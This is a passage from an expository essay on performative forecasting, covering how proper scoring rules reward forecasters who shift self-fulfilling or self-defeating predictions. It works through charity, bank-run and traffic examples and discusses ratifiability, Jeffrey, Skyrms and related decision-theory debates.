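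In both examples the forecaster pushes the chance away from one half, where the event is hardest to predict. She does this by moving her report away from one half if the forecast is self-fulfilling, and towards one half if it is self-defeating. So if the influence is modest and the forecaster is optimizing a Brier score, a reader needs to know only the sign of the feedback to tell which way to correct a published forecast.

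For a straight-line map with fixed point p* and slope α below one half, the size of the shift has a simple formula:

p − ½ = (p* − ½)(1 − α)/(1 − 2α),

unless this takes p outside the range from 0 to 1, in which case the best report is the nearer endpoint. With a slope of 0.2, the forecaster stretches the distance from one half by a third, from 0.2 to 0.267. With a slope of −0.5, she shrinks it by a quarter.

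The formula also gives the recommendations for the mixed version of the charity appeal, in which insiders who foresaw the forecast supply half of the response. EDT uses the full slope of 0.2 and recommends 0.767. If the forecaster is almost certain that she will print 0.7, CDT uses 0.63 + 0.1p, which has the same fixed point but half the slope, and recommends 0.725.

### How much influence it takes to reach certainty

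As the slope rises, the best report moves to an endpoint well before the feedback becomes overwhelming. If the charity's accurate forecast stays at 0.7 but donors respond more strongly, the best report reaches 1 at a slope of 0.375. The forecaster then reports that success is certain when its chance is about 0.81.

For a straight-line map with slope α, the second derivative of the loss is 2 − 4α, which is positive when α is below one half and negative when it is above. When α is above one half, the loss curve is therefore concave, and the best report is always 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to the fixed point.

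Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found this threshold in a much more general setting. Their result uses the strength of the feedback, how sharply the loss curves as the prediction changes (γ), and how far a change in the outcome can alter the slope of the loss (β). If the feedback is weaker than γ/(2β), the loss must be convex, or bowl-shaped, under a condition that holds for any yes-or-no outcome with a straight-line feedback map. For the Brier loss, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is one half.

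Above the threshold, an accurate report can be the worst one available. Miller and colleagues prove this with an example in which the only stable point has the highest loss. The same thing happens with the charity's loss function when f(p) = 0.5 + 0.6(p − 0.5). The only accurate report is then 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25. Every other report has a lower expected loss, and printing 0 or 1 reduces it to 0.20.

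A forecaster might revise her report repeatedly, each time printing the chance that her last figure produced. Her revisions settle on the fixed point as long as the slope is below 1, twice the convexity threshold of one half. When the slope is between one half and 1, her revisions can therefore look like steady improvement and yet lead to the report with the worst expected score. Whether that is a defect depends on what one wants from her. Miller and colleagues want low loss and treat the result as a warning against stable points. A reader who wants an accurate figure has no reason to object to 0.5 in this example, since the alternative is a false claim of certainty.

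### Why certainty pays

In Leap, another of Greaves's cases, the incentive towards certainty appears even though any credence Bob adopts would be accurate. Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and confidence helps him. If his credence that he will succeed is p, his chance of success is also p, so the map is f(p) = p. His expected loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a credence of one half and zero at 0 and 1. Because his belief causes the chance, CDT and EDT agree that he should be certain. They don't determine whether he should be certain that he will cross or certain that he will fall, because both have the same perfect score.

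The incentive does not depend on the Brier loss. For any fixed report, the expected score is a linear function of the true chance, because it is the average of the scores for the two outcomes, weighted by their chances. Under a proper scoring rule, an honest report has the highest expected score. So if G(q) is the expected score of an honest report when the chance is q, the graph of G is the upper edge of a family of straight lines. This makes G convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. Oesterheld and colleagues cite a theorem from Gneiting and Raftery that every strictly proper rule corresponds to a strictly convex G.

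A fixed point between two others is therefore never the best of the three. The bank forecaster has no reason to print 0.6 under any strictly proper rule, because either 0.1 or 0.9 must score better. Which of those two scores better depends on the rule. They tie under the Brier rule, with an expected loss of 0.09 each, and also under the logarithmic rule.

Her choice between the two ends depends on how certain each can make the outcome. She can lower the chance of a run to about 0.08 or raise it to 0.946, so she can make the bank's failure more predictable than its survival by less than three percentage points. Her score reflects no other difference between a calm town and a ruined one.

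The logarithmic rule prevents a claim of complete certainty here, because a forecaster who reports 1 suffers an infinite penalty if the run does not happen. The forecaster still has an incentive to report a probability close to 1. For the same bank map, the best report under this rule is about 0.97, and the true chance of a run given that report is about 0.94.

In Greaves's Promotion case, the optimal report is honest. Alice hopes for a promotion, but her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence, and she can't hide what she believes. If her credence that she will get the promotion is p, her chance is 1 − p. Her expected loss is 3p² − 3p + 1, which is smallest at one half, the only credence that equals the resulting chance. Moving her credence away from one half makes the event more predictable, but the chance moves in the opposite direction, and the squared error rises by more than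 the unpredictability falls. For example, a credence of 0.6 gives a chance of 0.4, which lowers the unpredictability by 0.01 but raises the squared error by 0.04.

An honest report is still optimal in Promotion because the fixed point is exactly one half, where the factor (1 − 2p) is zero. If the boss were slightly more generous, so that the chance was 1.1 − p for credences of 0.1 and above, the accurate credence would be 0.55 and the optimal one about 0.533.

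### How often honest reports are optimal

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no other strictly proper rule always makes an accurate report optimal either. For any such rule and any number strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a map whose only fixed point is that number, but on which a different report scores better. They start from Bob's map, on which every report is accurate. Since G is strictly convex, some report scores better than the chosen one. They then tilt the map very slightly, so that only the chosen report remains accurate. The scores change so little that the other report still scores better.

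For example, the map f(p) = 0.035 + 0.95p has a single fixed point at 0.7. Printing 0.7 has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. Printing 1 makes the chance 0.985, so the expected loss is 0.015.

This shows that counterexamples exist for every rule, and a further theorem in the same paper concerns how common they are. An accurate report strictly between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if the feedback map or G is flat at that point. For the Brier loss, the condition is f′(p) = 0 or p = ½. Suppose the map is generated by a random process that produces smooth curves and gives no particular combination of height and slope a positive probability. The map then has zero probability of meeting the diagonal exactly where it is flat or exactly at ½, so with probability 1 no optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 is a fixed point.

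The theorem excludes forecasts that don't influence the outcome, since their maps are flat everywhere, and for them honesty is optimal as usual. It also covers only exact accuracy, so a report of 0.7001 counts as inaccurate when the chance is 0.7. One therefore needs to measure the size of the error before drawing any practical conclusion.

### How large the errors are

For two outcomes and a smooth rule, an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

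p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p)/G″(p).

The error on the left depends on three quantities:

- f′(p) is the forecaster's influence on the chance.
- G′(p) is the rate at which the honest score improves as the chance rises, and so her incentive to move the chance.
- G″(p) is how sharply the rule penalizes a small misreport.

Oesterheld and colleagues turn this relation into an upper bound that also covers endpoints and forecasts with more than two outcomes. The inaccuracy is at most the influence times the incentive, divided by the sharpness.

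Under the Brier loss with two outcomes, the gap between report and chance is at most the slope times |p − ½|, and so at most half the steepest slope. For the charity appeal, this upper bound is 0.1 and the actual gap is 0.053. The logarithmic rule has a lower bound on the gap, about 0.22 times the steepest slope, because it curves much more sharply near 0 and 1.

If the map's steepest slope, L, is below 1, the optimal report under the Brier score lies at most L/(2(1 − L)) from the fixed point. For the charity, this bound is 0.125 and the actual distance is 0.067. The bound grows without limit as L approaches 1. Oesterheld and colleagues show that no strictly proper rule avoids this problem, because under each one, some maps with L near 1 have an optimal report almost as far from the fixed point as the scale allows. A report far from the fixed point can still be nearly accurate. With the map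 0.035 + 0.95p, the forecaster prints 1 instead of the fixed point, 0.7, but the resulting probability is 0.985, so the report is wrong by only 0.015.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a similar result for machine-learning models in 2020. Under suitable conditions on the loss, every stable point lies close to every optimum, so retraining until the model stops changing gives nearly the lowest loss. Miller and colleagues object that in many settings the distance the theorem allows is so large that it rules nothing out.

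To compare the bounds with actual errors, Oesterheld and colleagues computed optimal reports under the Brier score for straight-line maps with two outcomes, varying the fixed point and taking slopes from 0 to 1. Up to a slope of one half, the worst error reached the theoretical bound. For example, with a slope of 0.2 and an accurate forecast of 0.875, the best report is 1 and the true chance is 0.9, an error of 0.1, or half the slope. Above one half, the worst error shrinks from its maximum of about 0.25, because the report cannot exceed 1 and the true chance moves closer to 1 as the slope increases.

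They then generated 1,000 random linear maps for forecasts with five outcomes and searched for each map's optimal report and fixed point. They stopped 52 searches that had not finished within two minutes, which left 948. They measured distance as the square root of the sum of squared differences across all five probabilities. On this measure, moving seven percentage points from one outcome to another is a distance of about 0.1.

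| | Mean | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy of the optimal report | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Its distance from the fixed point | 0.152 | 0.044 | 0.092 | 0.210 |

Inaccuracy had a correlation of 0.31 with influence and a stronger one, 0.41, with the fixed point's distance from the uniform forecast, which gives each outcome a probability of one fifth. This fits the formula for two outcomes, where a forecaster with a fixed point at one half has no incentive to move her report slightly away from it. The bound based on influence alone exceeded the actual inaccuracy by 0.40 on average. A bound that also uses the forecaster's actual report exceeded it by only 0.06 on average, but nobody can compute that bound until she has reported.

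Oesterheld and colleagues call this a toy setting, and we can infer little about any real forecaster from the averages. The random maps gave the report a great deal of influence. The published averages imply a typical strength of about 0.56, compared with 0.2 for the charity appeal, and few newspapers or agencies influence events that much. The simulation does show that when influence is strong, an optimal report is usually wrong by a noticeable amount, and not only in contrived examples.

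### Changing the scoring rule

The person who commissions the forecast does not know the feedback map, but she chooses the scoring rule. She might look for a rule that keeps the error small on every map whose slope is at most some limit L. The error formula shows that she needs G′(p)/G″(p) to be small everywhere. An exponential G can have this property, because the ratio is the same at every p.

Oesterheld and colleagues use such a rule for forecasts with two outcomes. In its simplest form, the forecaster receives e^(Kp)(1 + K(1 − p)) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1 − Kp) if it doesn't, for some positive number K. If the chance is a fixed q, her expected payment is e^(Kp)(1 + K(q − p)), which is highest at p = q, so the rule is strictly proper. If the chance is f(p), an optimal report strictly between 0 and 1 satisfies

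p − f(p) = f′(p)/K.

Her error is therefore at most L/K, so a large enough K makes it as small as we like. The published proof sets K too small, but doubling it restores the guarantee.

With K = 20, the charity's forecaster would print 0.7125, with a true chance of 0.7025. The bank map's steepest slope is about 1.245, so keeping the error within 0.01 requires a K of about 125. The forecaster then prints about 0.913, and the chance of a run is about 0.908. This is accurate enough for most purposes, but she has still chosen the alarming forecast over the calm one. The rule gives higher scores to honest reports at the top of the scale, so she chooses a report near the highest fixed point.

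Reversing the rule by applying it to the probability of no run would lead the forecaster to print about 0.095, with a true chance of about 0.098. A commissioner who knows which outcome she would rather avoid can therefore use the rule's direction to select the better fixed point at the ends, but not to obtain one in the middle.

The drawback of the exponential rule is that the penalty for a given misreport grows in proportion to e^(Kq), where q is the true chance. With K = 20, an error that costs the forecaster one cent when the chance is 0.1 costs her almost $90,000 when the chance is 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that it would be unrealistic to pay a human expert this way, and that an AI model trained on such a rule might predict far worse in the range where the penalties are small.

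They prove that under any proper rule with this kind of guarantee, the penalty for the same small misreport must vary with the true chance, even between middling probabilities, and that the ratio between the largest and smallest penalties must grow exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. For maps with slopes up to 1 and chances between 0.25 and 0.75, their formula gives a minimum ratio of about 7 if the permitted error is 0.01 and about 1,100 if it is 0.005.

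With three or more outcomes, even uneven stakes cannot make the error arbitrarily small. With two outcomes, a misreport can only move the forecast up or down a single scale, and the rule can penalize every such move heavily. A forecast over three outcomes is a point in a triangle, and the honest score G is a surface above it. If the forecaster misreports along a contour, where G is constant, the penalty is small compared with what she gains if the true probabilities shift to where G is higher. Oesterheld and colleagues construct a feedback map in which moving the report along a contour shifts the true probabilities in this way, so the gain exceeds the penalty.

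When feedback is weak, no rule can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times the limit on the feedback's strength. The theorem therefore rules out eliminating the error entirely, but the constant in the proof is only about 0.013, so it doesn't show that the remaining errors must be large.

Adding a penalty for extreme predictions to the loss can also bring optimal and stable predictions closer together. Perdomo and colleagues use such a penalty in machine learning, but Oesterheld and colleagues reject it for forecasts because the resulting scoring rule is no longer proper. It would lead even a weather forecaster, who cannot affect whether it rains, to misreport the chance of rain.

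Later proposals change what the payment depends on. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) considers forecasters whose conditional predictions guide a decision-maker's choice of action, and scores them against one another in a zero-sum competition. To see why this can help, suppose two forecasters predict the same event and each receives her rival's Brier loss minus her own. The event's unpredictability adds equally to both losses and cancels out, so neither forecaster can profit merely by making the event more predictable.

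*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* proposes paying the forecaster according to an unbiased estimate of the gap between her forecast and the distribution it brings about. For the Brier loss, this would mean charging her only for (p − f(p))², so that all accurate reports would tie for the best score. An ordinary scoring rule cannot do this from a single yes-or-no outcome, because the expected payment for any given report is linear in the chance of a yes, while the squared error is quadratic.

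Scoring the forecast against two outcomes would be enough to remove the forecaster's incentive to influence events. Suppose that two similar banks each face the same chance f(p) of a run after the newspaper prints p, and let y₁ and y₂ be 1 for a run and 0 for no run. If the runs are independent and the forecaster's penalty is (p − y₁)(p − y₂), her expected penalty is exactly (p − f(p))². She would then have no reason to prefer 0.9 to 0.1, or to exaggerate either. But if a run at one bank tends to set off a run at the other, the expected penalty also includes the covariance of the two runs. She can then lower it by choosing a forecast that reduces the covariance, which gives her an incentive to influence events again.

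## Testing whether a report is ratifiable

When depositors act on an earlier prediction of the forecast, the report CDT recommends depends on what the forecaster expects to print. The ratificationist test does not depend on this expectation. A report passes if it still looks best on the supposition that she has finally decided on it. The results differ depending on whether depositors respond to the published forecast or to a prediction of it, and in some cases no report passes, or several do.

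### Jeffrey's definition

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) set out a classic form of evidential decision theory. He added a section on ratifiability to the second edition (1983, revised 1990). Jeffrey calls an act ratifiable if it has the highest expected value when calculated with the credences the agent thinks she would have if she finally decided to perform it. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, quotes Jeffrey's motto: "Choose for the person you expect to be when you have chosen."

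Sobel makes the definition exact by treating the decision and the performance as separate events. Write D(a) for the event that the agent finally decides on act a. The evidential value of doing b after deciding on a is

V(b | D(a)) = Σ Cr(s | b and D(a)) · u(b, s),

and a is ratifiable if V(a | D(a)) ≥ V(b | D(a)) for every alternative b.

The right-hand side describes an agent who decides on one act and then performs another. If deciding on an act guaranteed performing it, that combination would have a probability of zero, and the conditional credence would be undefined. Jeffrey's test therefore requires the agent to give such a slip some positive probability, however small. Jeffrey mentions a stroke that stops a prisoner from confessing after he has decided to, and a dose of sodium pentothal that makes him confess after he has decided not to. A change of mind doesn't count as a slip, because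 the test supposes that the decision is final. For a newspaper forecaster, a slip could be a printer's error that changes the 0.1 she decided on to 0.9.

### A repair for evidential theory

Jeffrey had come to think that EDT gives the wrong advice in Newcomb's problem, but he did not want to build causal notions into the theory. Distinguishing between deciding on an act and performing it seemed to let him avoid them.

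Suppose an agent has decided to take only the closed box. The predictor almost certainly foresaw that decision, so the million is almost certainly there. If her hand slips and she takes both boxes, the slip is no evidence about the prediction, and she leaves with $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. Taking one box is therefore not ratifiable. If she has decided on both boxes, the closed box is probably empty, and taking both still gains her $1,000. Only taking both boxes is ratifiable, so this test agrees with CDT even though it uses only evidential reasoning.

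The repair depends on what slips are evidence of. Jeffrey discusses two prisoners who each see their own choice as a strong clue to the other's. If both confess, each serves four years, and if neither does, each serves one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves ten. If a slip by one prisoner is no evidence about the other, only confessing is ratifiable. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen suggested a variant in which whatever would stop one prisoner from carrying out a decision would probably stop the other too. A prisoner who has decided to confess but slips into silence can then expect his partner to be silent too, and to serve one year instead of four. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable in this variant, and by the same reasoning silence is.

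Jeffrey still thought that confessing was right, and he gave up the doctrine. According to Sobel, Jeffrey had believed the doctrine in 1981 but changed his mind while finishing the edition that contains it, where he wrote that the rule solves many of the troublesome cases but "alas! not all". Sobel finds van Fraassen's variant implausible because two prisoners rarely have strokes or accidents at the same time, but he points out that a general rule has to cover every possible case.

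In his later text *Decision*, Jeffrey records that ratifiability "proved to break down in certain cases". By then he doubted that Newcomb problems were decision problems at all. He argues that in an ordinary decision, an agent's credences in the outcomes conditional on her acts stay constant while she makes up her mind. He contrasts this with a smoker who, in his view, is finding out how her mind is already made up. She accepts the statistician R. A. Fisher's hypothesis that a single gene both inclines people to smoke and causes cancer. At first she thinks she has a 9.3% chance of cancer if she continues and 2.5% if she quits. If she found out which form of the gene she had, both figures would change to 20% if it was the bad form or 1% if it was the good one.

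If the analysts are perfectly accurate, the foreseen bank run does not show this symptom. The forecaster's credence in a run conditional on printing p stays at f(p) throughout her deliberation. Jeffrey considers the same extreme for Newcomb's problem and accepts that taking one box would then have the higher evidential value up to the moment of decision. He objects that the premise is "very hard to swallow as a real possibility".

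### The causal restatement

Causal decision theorists kept the test and removed the gap. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, defines the expected value of b on the supposition of a as

U(b | a) = Σ Cr(k | a) · u(b, k),

where each k is a causal state. An act a is ratifiable if U(a | a) ≥ U(b | a) for every alternative b.

The agent first works out which causal states would be likely if she were going to do a, then compares all her acts by their effects in those states. She does not need a credence about deciding on a but performing b, because b enters the formula only through its effects. Van Fraassen's correlated slips therefore no longer matter. But the restatement requires her to identify the causal states, the kind of judgement Jeffrey had hoped to leave out of the theory.

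U(a | a) equals V(a), the evidential value of the act being tested, but for a rival act b, U(b | a) generally differs from V(b). The test therefore compares the evidential value of the candidate with the causal values of its rivals.

Skyrms gives a reason to want a ratifiable act. If an agent chooses one, and her only new evidence is that she has chosen it, her credences become the ones that the test used. The act then has the highest expected value under CDT when she performs it. If she instead chooses an unratifiable act, she would prefer a different act by the time she performs it.

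He also proves that a forecaster with enough self-knowledge must already be certain that she will print a ratifiable report. This holds if she knows that she will receive one of finitely many pieces of information, update on it and then follow CDT, and if she knows what she would print in each case. The information can be trivial or come from just thinking. In the foreseen bank run, a forecaster who gives equal credence to printing 0.1 and 0.9 can meet these conditions if she is waiting for a message that will settle which one she prints. If she expects no message, she cannot meet them, because CDT recommends 0.5 and she gives zero credence to printing that.

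### What each kind of forecast allows

In the foreseen version, suppose the forecaster has decided to report p. The analysts have predicted p, so the chance of a run stays at f(p) whatever she prints, and her best report is f(p). The ratifiable reports are therefore the fixed points, where f(p) = p. These are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 for the bank and 0.7 for the charity appeal.

The report that EDT prefers fails this test. If the bank forecaster has decided to print 1, the analysts have already frightened the depositors, and the chance of a run is 0.946. Printing 1 then has an expected Brier loss of 0.054, compared with about 0.051 for printing 0.946. If the charity forecaster has decided to print 0.767, the chance of success is about 0.713, and she would score slightly better by printing that.

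In the published version, there is only one causal state to consider, so the forecaster learns nothing new by supposing that she has decided on a report. If she then publishes a different one, the chance changes with it. The only ratifiable reports are therefore those with the best expected score once their effects are counted, which are 0.767 for the charity and 1 for the bank. This means an accurate report may not be ratifiable. For the charity, 0.7 is accurate, but a forecaster who has decided on it still does better by publishing 0.767.

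In the foreseen version, Jeffrey's original test can give a different answer, depending on what the analysts foresee. If they foresee her decision but not a printer's error, a misprint leaves the chance at f(p), and the fixed points pass as before. If they foresee even misprints, the chance depends on the number actually printed. Conditional on a decision to print 0.1 and a misprint of 1, the chance of a run is then 0.946, and the misprint has the better expected score. The report that EDT recommends would pass Jeffrey's test, for the same reason that silence passed it in van Fraassen's version of the prisoners. The causal restatement still selects the fixed points, because the misprint does not cause the depositors' fear. Below, "ratifiable" has the causal sense.

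### When the outcome responds to both

Many real forecasts would fall between the two versions. Some people read the forecast, and others have acted already because they knew what it would say. Let λ be the weight of the printed report in the response, from 0 to 1. If the forecaster has decided on d and prints p, the chance of the event is

f(λp + (1 − λ)d).

Setting λ = 0 gives the foreseen version and λ = 1 the published one. To find a ratifiable report under the Brier loss, hold d fixed, differentiate the expected loss with respect to p, and then set d equal to p. If the map is smooth, a ratifiable report strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

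p − f(p) = λ f′(p)(p − ½).

The left-hand side is the error of the report, and the formula ties it to the part of the influence that is causal. For the charity appeal, the solution is

p = (0.56 − 0.1λ)/(0.8 − 0.2λ).

The following figures are illustrations worked out from the two maps.

| Weight of the printed report, λ | Ratifiable report, charity | Chance it produces | Ratifiable reports, bank |
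|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.729 | 0.706 | about 0.045, and 1 |
| 1 | 0.767 | 0.713 | 1 |

EDT recommends 0.767 for the charity and 1 for the bank in every row.

In the charity appeal, λ = 0.5 because insiders supply half of the response. Under CDT, the best report was 0.725 for a forecaster almost certain she would print 0.7. But if she decides on 0.725, the insiders will have foreseen that, and the best report becomes about 0.728. Only 0.729 remains the best report once she has decided on it.

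For the bank, solutions to the equation are only candidates, and one still has to compare their losses with those of other reports. With λ = 0.5, there is a solution near 0.53, but a forecaster who had decided on that figure would do better by reporting either a higher or a lower one, so it is not ratifiable. A calm report and an alarming one are both ratifiable. The calm report is no longer accurate, since a report of 0.045 produces a chance of about 0.084.

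### When no report passes

In 1978 Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case now known as Death in Damascus. A man in Damascus learns that Death has an appointment with him the next day, either there or in Aleppo. Death chose the city in advance, using a highly reliable prediction of where the man would be. Whichever city the man decides on, he should expect Death there and the other city looks safer, so neither choice is ratifiable.

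Skyrms gives a version with unequal stakes, the Mean Demon. The agent loses 50 if she takes the first act and the demon foresaw it, 100 if she takes the second and the demon foresaw that, and nothing if the demon was wrong. Again neither act is ratifiable, so she cannot have all the self-knowledge that Skyrms's proof assumes. If she knows only that she will follow CDT, not how she would break a tie, and she expects no new information, then her credence that the demon foresaw the first act must be 2/3. This makes the expected loss from either act 33⅓.

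The traffic service has the same problem when drivers act on a prediction of its report. If it decides to print 0.2, drivers take to the road and 0.8 becomes the best report, but if it decides to print 0.8, they stay away and 0.2 becomes the best. No other report is ratifiable either, because the function from predicted reports to resulting probabilities has no fixed point. If drivers respond to the printed report instead, 0.5 is ratifiable but inaccurate.

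Randomizing helps the man in Damascus only if Death can't foresee the result. Suppose he can toss a fair coin to choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death can foresee that he will toss it but not how it will land. Death is then equally likely to be in either city, so every option gives the man an even chance of survival, and tossing the coin is ratifiable. If Death can also foresee how the coin will land, a man who follows it is certain to die. On the supposition that he will toss it, he would have an even chance of escaping if he ignored the coin and went to Aleppo, so tossing it is not ratifiable. Skyrms adds that the drawbacks of a random device might outweigh its benefits, and he warns against assuming that a ratifiable act exists.

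No mixture of reports is ratifiable for a forecaster who has a strictly proper score and can report any probability, even if the analysts foresee only the probabilities with which she will choose her report. Suppose she mixes 0.2 and 0.8. However the drivers respond, there is some overall chance q of a jam. Given that chance, printing q has a strictly better expected score than printing any other figure, so it also has a better expected score than the mixture. A mixture can be ratifiable if her choice of words is restricted. Suppose she can say only "jam unlikely" or "jam likely", which the scorer treats as 0.2 and 0.8, and the drivers can only guess which she will say. If she chooses at random with equal probabilities and they guess in the same way, the chance of a jam is 0.5. Both statements then have an expected loss of 0.34, so the mixture is ratifiable.

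Rabinowicz (2012), in *Ratifiability and stability*, first published in 1988, discusses Jeffrey's maxim that an agent should make decisions he can ratify once he has made them. Skyrms attributes to him the advice that, when no act is ratifiable, an agent should choose the act with the highest expected value by his present credences and accept the regret that will follow. On this advice, the traffic service would print its present estimate of the chance, so a service that expected to print a low figure would print a high one. Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, reject both CDT and EDT. Under their functional decision theory, an agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best result, taking into account every place where that procedure operates. If the drivers predict the service's report by running the same procedure, the service would print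 0.5 under this theory, as it would under EDT.

### When several reports pass

The foreseen bank run has three ratifiable reports. In a smaller example from Skyrms, the Nice Demon rewards an agent for doing what he predicted. She gets 1 for the first act if he predicted it, 2 for the second if he predicted that, and otherwise nothing. Both acts are ratifiable. If she is 90% confident that he predicted the first, CDT recommends it, because its expected value is 0.9 and the second's is 0.2. EDT recommends the second, because she would certainly get 2 if she chose it.

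*Back to ratificationism?* reports that adding a ratifiability constraint to CDT was a popular response to troublesome cases in the early 1980s. It distinguishes two ways to choose among the ratifiable acts. The agent can take the one with the highest expected value by her present credences, or the one with the highest expected value on the supposition that she chooses it. In the Nice Demon case, she takes the act worth 1 under the first rule and the act worth 2 under the second.

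The first rule can lead a forecaster to a poor report. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to print 0.1 or 0.9 in the foreseen bank run. Her present credence in a run is then 0.5, so the rule selects 0.6, the closest ratifiable report. Once she has decided on 0.6, her expected loss is 0.24, compared with 0.09 if she had decided on 0.1 or 0.9.

The second rule excludes 0.6 but leaves a tie between 0.1 and 0.9. It also favors the more extreme of two equally accurate forecasts, because the scoring rule gives that forecast a higher expected score. If the alarming fixed point were 0.95 instead of 0.9, the forecaster would choose it over the calm forecast of 0.1. Oesterheld and colleagues regard an incentive to bring about more predictable fixed points as undesirable even when the forecasts are accurate.

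In fixed-point decision theory (FixDT), which Abram Demski and others developed, an agent begins with a map from the credences she might adopt to the chances that would follow, much like the feedback map. She may adopt only a fixed point of that map, and she chooses the one with the highest expected utility, where utility can cover anything she cares about. Under FixDT, a newspaper that wanted the bank to survive would print 0.1.

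FixDT and ratificationism permit the same reports only when the forecast is foreseen. In the published charity appeal, FixDT requires a report of 0.7, which is not ratifiable, instead of 0.767, which is, because it rules out inaccurate reports before comparing consequences. FixDT also requires the agent's map to be continuous, so that an accurate report always exists. The traffic map would not qualify because it jumps at 0.5, although the agent could approximate it with a very steep slope.

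The theory's proponents hoped that it could account for action in general. If a robot's motor runs whenever the robot is confident that the motor will run, the robot can act by choosing among self-fulfilling beliefs. But an agent may never learn which self-fulfilling beliefs are available to it. Suppose a newspaper is 80% confident in the true bank map and 20% confident in a false map, on which the chance of a run is always halfway between the report and 0.9. The weighted average has only one fixed point, 0.9, so the newspaper prints 0.9. Runs then occur 90% of the time, as they would under either map, so the newspaper's records give it no reason to abandon the false map, and it never discovers that printing 0.1 would have been just as accurate.

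### Objections to requiring ratifiability

In Sobel's own counterexample, he is at the cinema and wants popcorn, but is nearly sure the vendor has sold out. He also believes that the cinema flashes a subliminal message on the screen if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will go to the lobby if and only if the message influences him. Going to the lobby for nothing would be very bad, and staying would be tolerable. Sobel thinks it is clear that he should stay, since he is nearly sure there is no popcorn.

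Going passes Jeffrey's test, and staying fails it. If Sobel had decided to go, he would be nearly sure that there was popcorn, and an accident on the way would not change that. If he had finally decided to stay but then found himself walking to the lobby, that would be evidence that the message had worked and that there was popcorn. So going looks better even supposing he has decided to stay.

The causal restatement answers half of this objection. On the supposition that the cinema-goer stays, there is probably no popcorn and going would be worse, so staying is ratifiable too. But the test still approves going, so excluding that option requires a further rule. If he compares the acts using his present credences, he should stay, which is the sensible answer. If he instead compares each act on the supposition that he chooses it, he should go, because going is then a sign of popcorn. The rule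 that uses present credences is also the one that leads the undecided bank forecaster to 0.6.

The only ratifiable option can also be a bad one. Skyrms describes a game in which a player's only ratifiable choice never does better than either alternative and sometimes does worse. A similar problem arises for a foreseen forecast with the map f(p) = 0.025 + 0.95p. The only ratifiable report is 0.5, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25, but a forecaster who prints 1 can expect a loss of 0.025. Her report of 1 is not ratifiable because, once she has decided on 1, the true chance is 0.975, and printing 0.975 instead would lower her expected loss by about 0.0006. If she had decided on 0.975, the chance would be about 0.951, and she would want to change her report again.

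A causal decision theorist can reply, as in Newcomb's problem, that no forecaster can choose what the analysts have already predicted. This explains why someone who has decided on 1 should prefer 0.975, but it doesn't show that she must keep looking until she finds a report with no better alternative. Someone who thinks 0.5 is absurd can treat ratifiability as one consideration among others and accept a report that falls very slightly short of it.

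Andy Egan proposed a well-known set of counterexamples to CDT in 2007. In one, Paul can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but not if he had to die for it. He is fairly sure that he is not a psychopath, but he also believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Given his present credences, CDT recommends pressing, which many people find reckless. Pressing is not ratifiable, because if Paul has decided to press, he is probably a psychopath and the button would probably kill him. Refraining isn't ratifiable either, because if he has decided to refrain, he is probably not a psychopath and pressing looks safe. A ratifiability requirement therefore rules out pressing but doesn't support refraining.

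One reply is that Paul applies CDT too early. His inclination to press the button is evidence about what kind of person he is, and *Back to ratificationism?* holds that a rational agent should use this evidence. As he becomes more inclined to press, his credence that he is a psychopath should rise, and CDT will stop recommending that he press. This reply defends CDT by changing Paul's credences, without adding a rule that his act be ratifiable.

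*Self-Reinforcing and Self-Frustrating Decisions* (Hare and Hedden 2015) examines theories on which what an agent ought to do sometimes depends on what she expects to do, a feature it calls Decision Dependence. CDT has this feature in the foreseen bank run. The ratifiability test does not, because it uses credences conditional on each act, and those need not change as the act becomes more or less likely. The dependence returns if the agent uses her present credences to choose among several ratifiable acts, or to choose when no act is ratifiable. *Tournament Decision Theory* responds to the same puzzles by comparing every pair of options separately and choosing the option that does best across these comparisons, so the chosen option need not be ratifiable.

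## Following deliberation until the report stops changing

Under plain CDT, a forecaster compares her possible reports once, using the credences she starts with. In the foreseen bank run, the comparison itself gives her new evidence. If she finds that 0.246 is the best report, she has reason to think she will print it. The analysts have then probably predicted that figure, and the chance of a run is probably lower than she had assumed. Deliberational decision theory requires her to take account of this evidence before she chooses.

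### One round of deliberation

Skyrms developed this approach in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). An agent begins with a credence in each act open to her, and these credences make up her state of indecision. She calculates each act's expected value under CDT, then averages these values, weighting each by her credence that she will perform the act. This average is the value of the status quo. She then becomes more confident that she will perform the acts whose value is above the average, adjusts her credences about the world to match, and repeats the process.

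Skyrms requires only that a rule for shifting the credences "seek the good". Such a rule raises the credence of an act only if that act is better than the status quo, and if any such acts exist, it must raise their combined credence.

Pacuit (2012), in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, sets out one of the rules from Skyrms's book. It adapts a construction that John Nash used to prove that finite games have equilibria. Let c(a) be the agent's credence that she will do a, and let the covetability of a be the amount by which its value exceeds that of the status quo, or zero if it does not. Her new credence is

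c′(a) = (k · c(a) + cov(a)) / (k + Σ cov(b)),

where the sum runs over all her acts. The positive number k is an index of caution, and a higher k means smaller steps. In Pacuit's example, an agent has a credence of 0.2 in an act worth 0.8 and a credence of 0.8 in an act worth 0.6. The status quo is worth 0.64, so the first act has a covetability of 0.16 and the second has none. With k = 10, her credence in the first act rises from 0.2 to about 0.213. With k = 1 it would rise to about 0.310.

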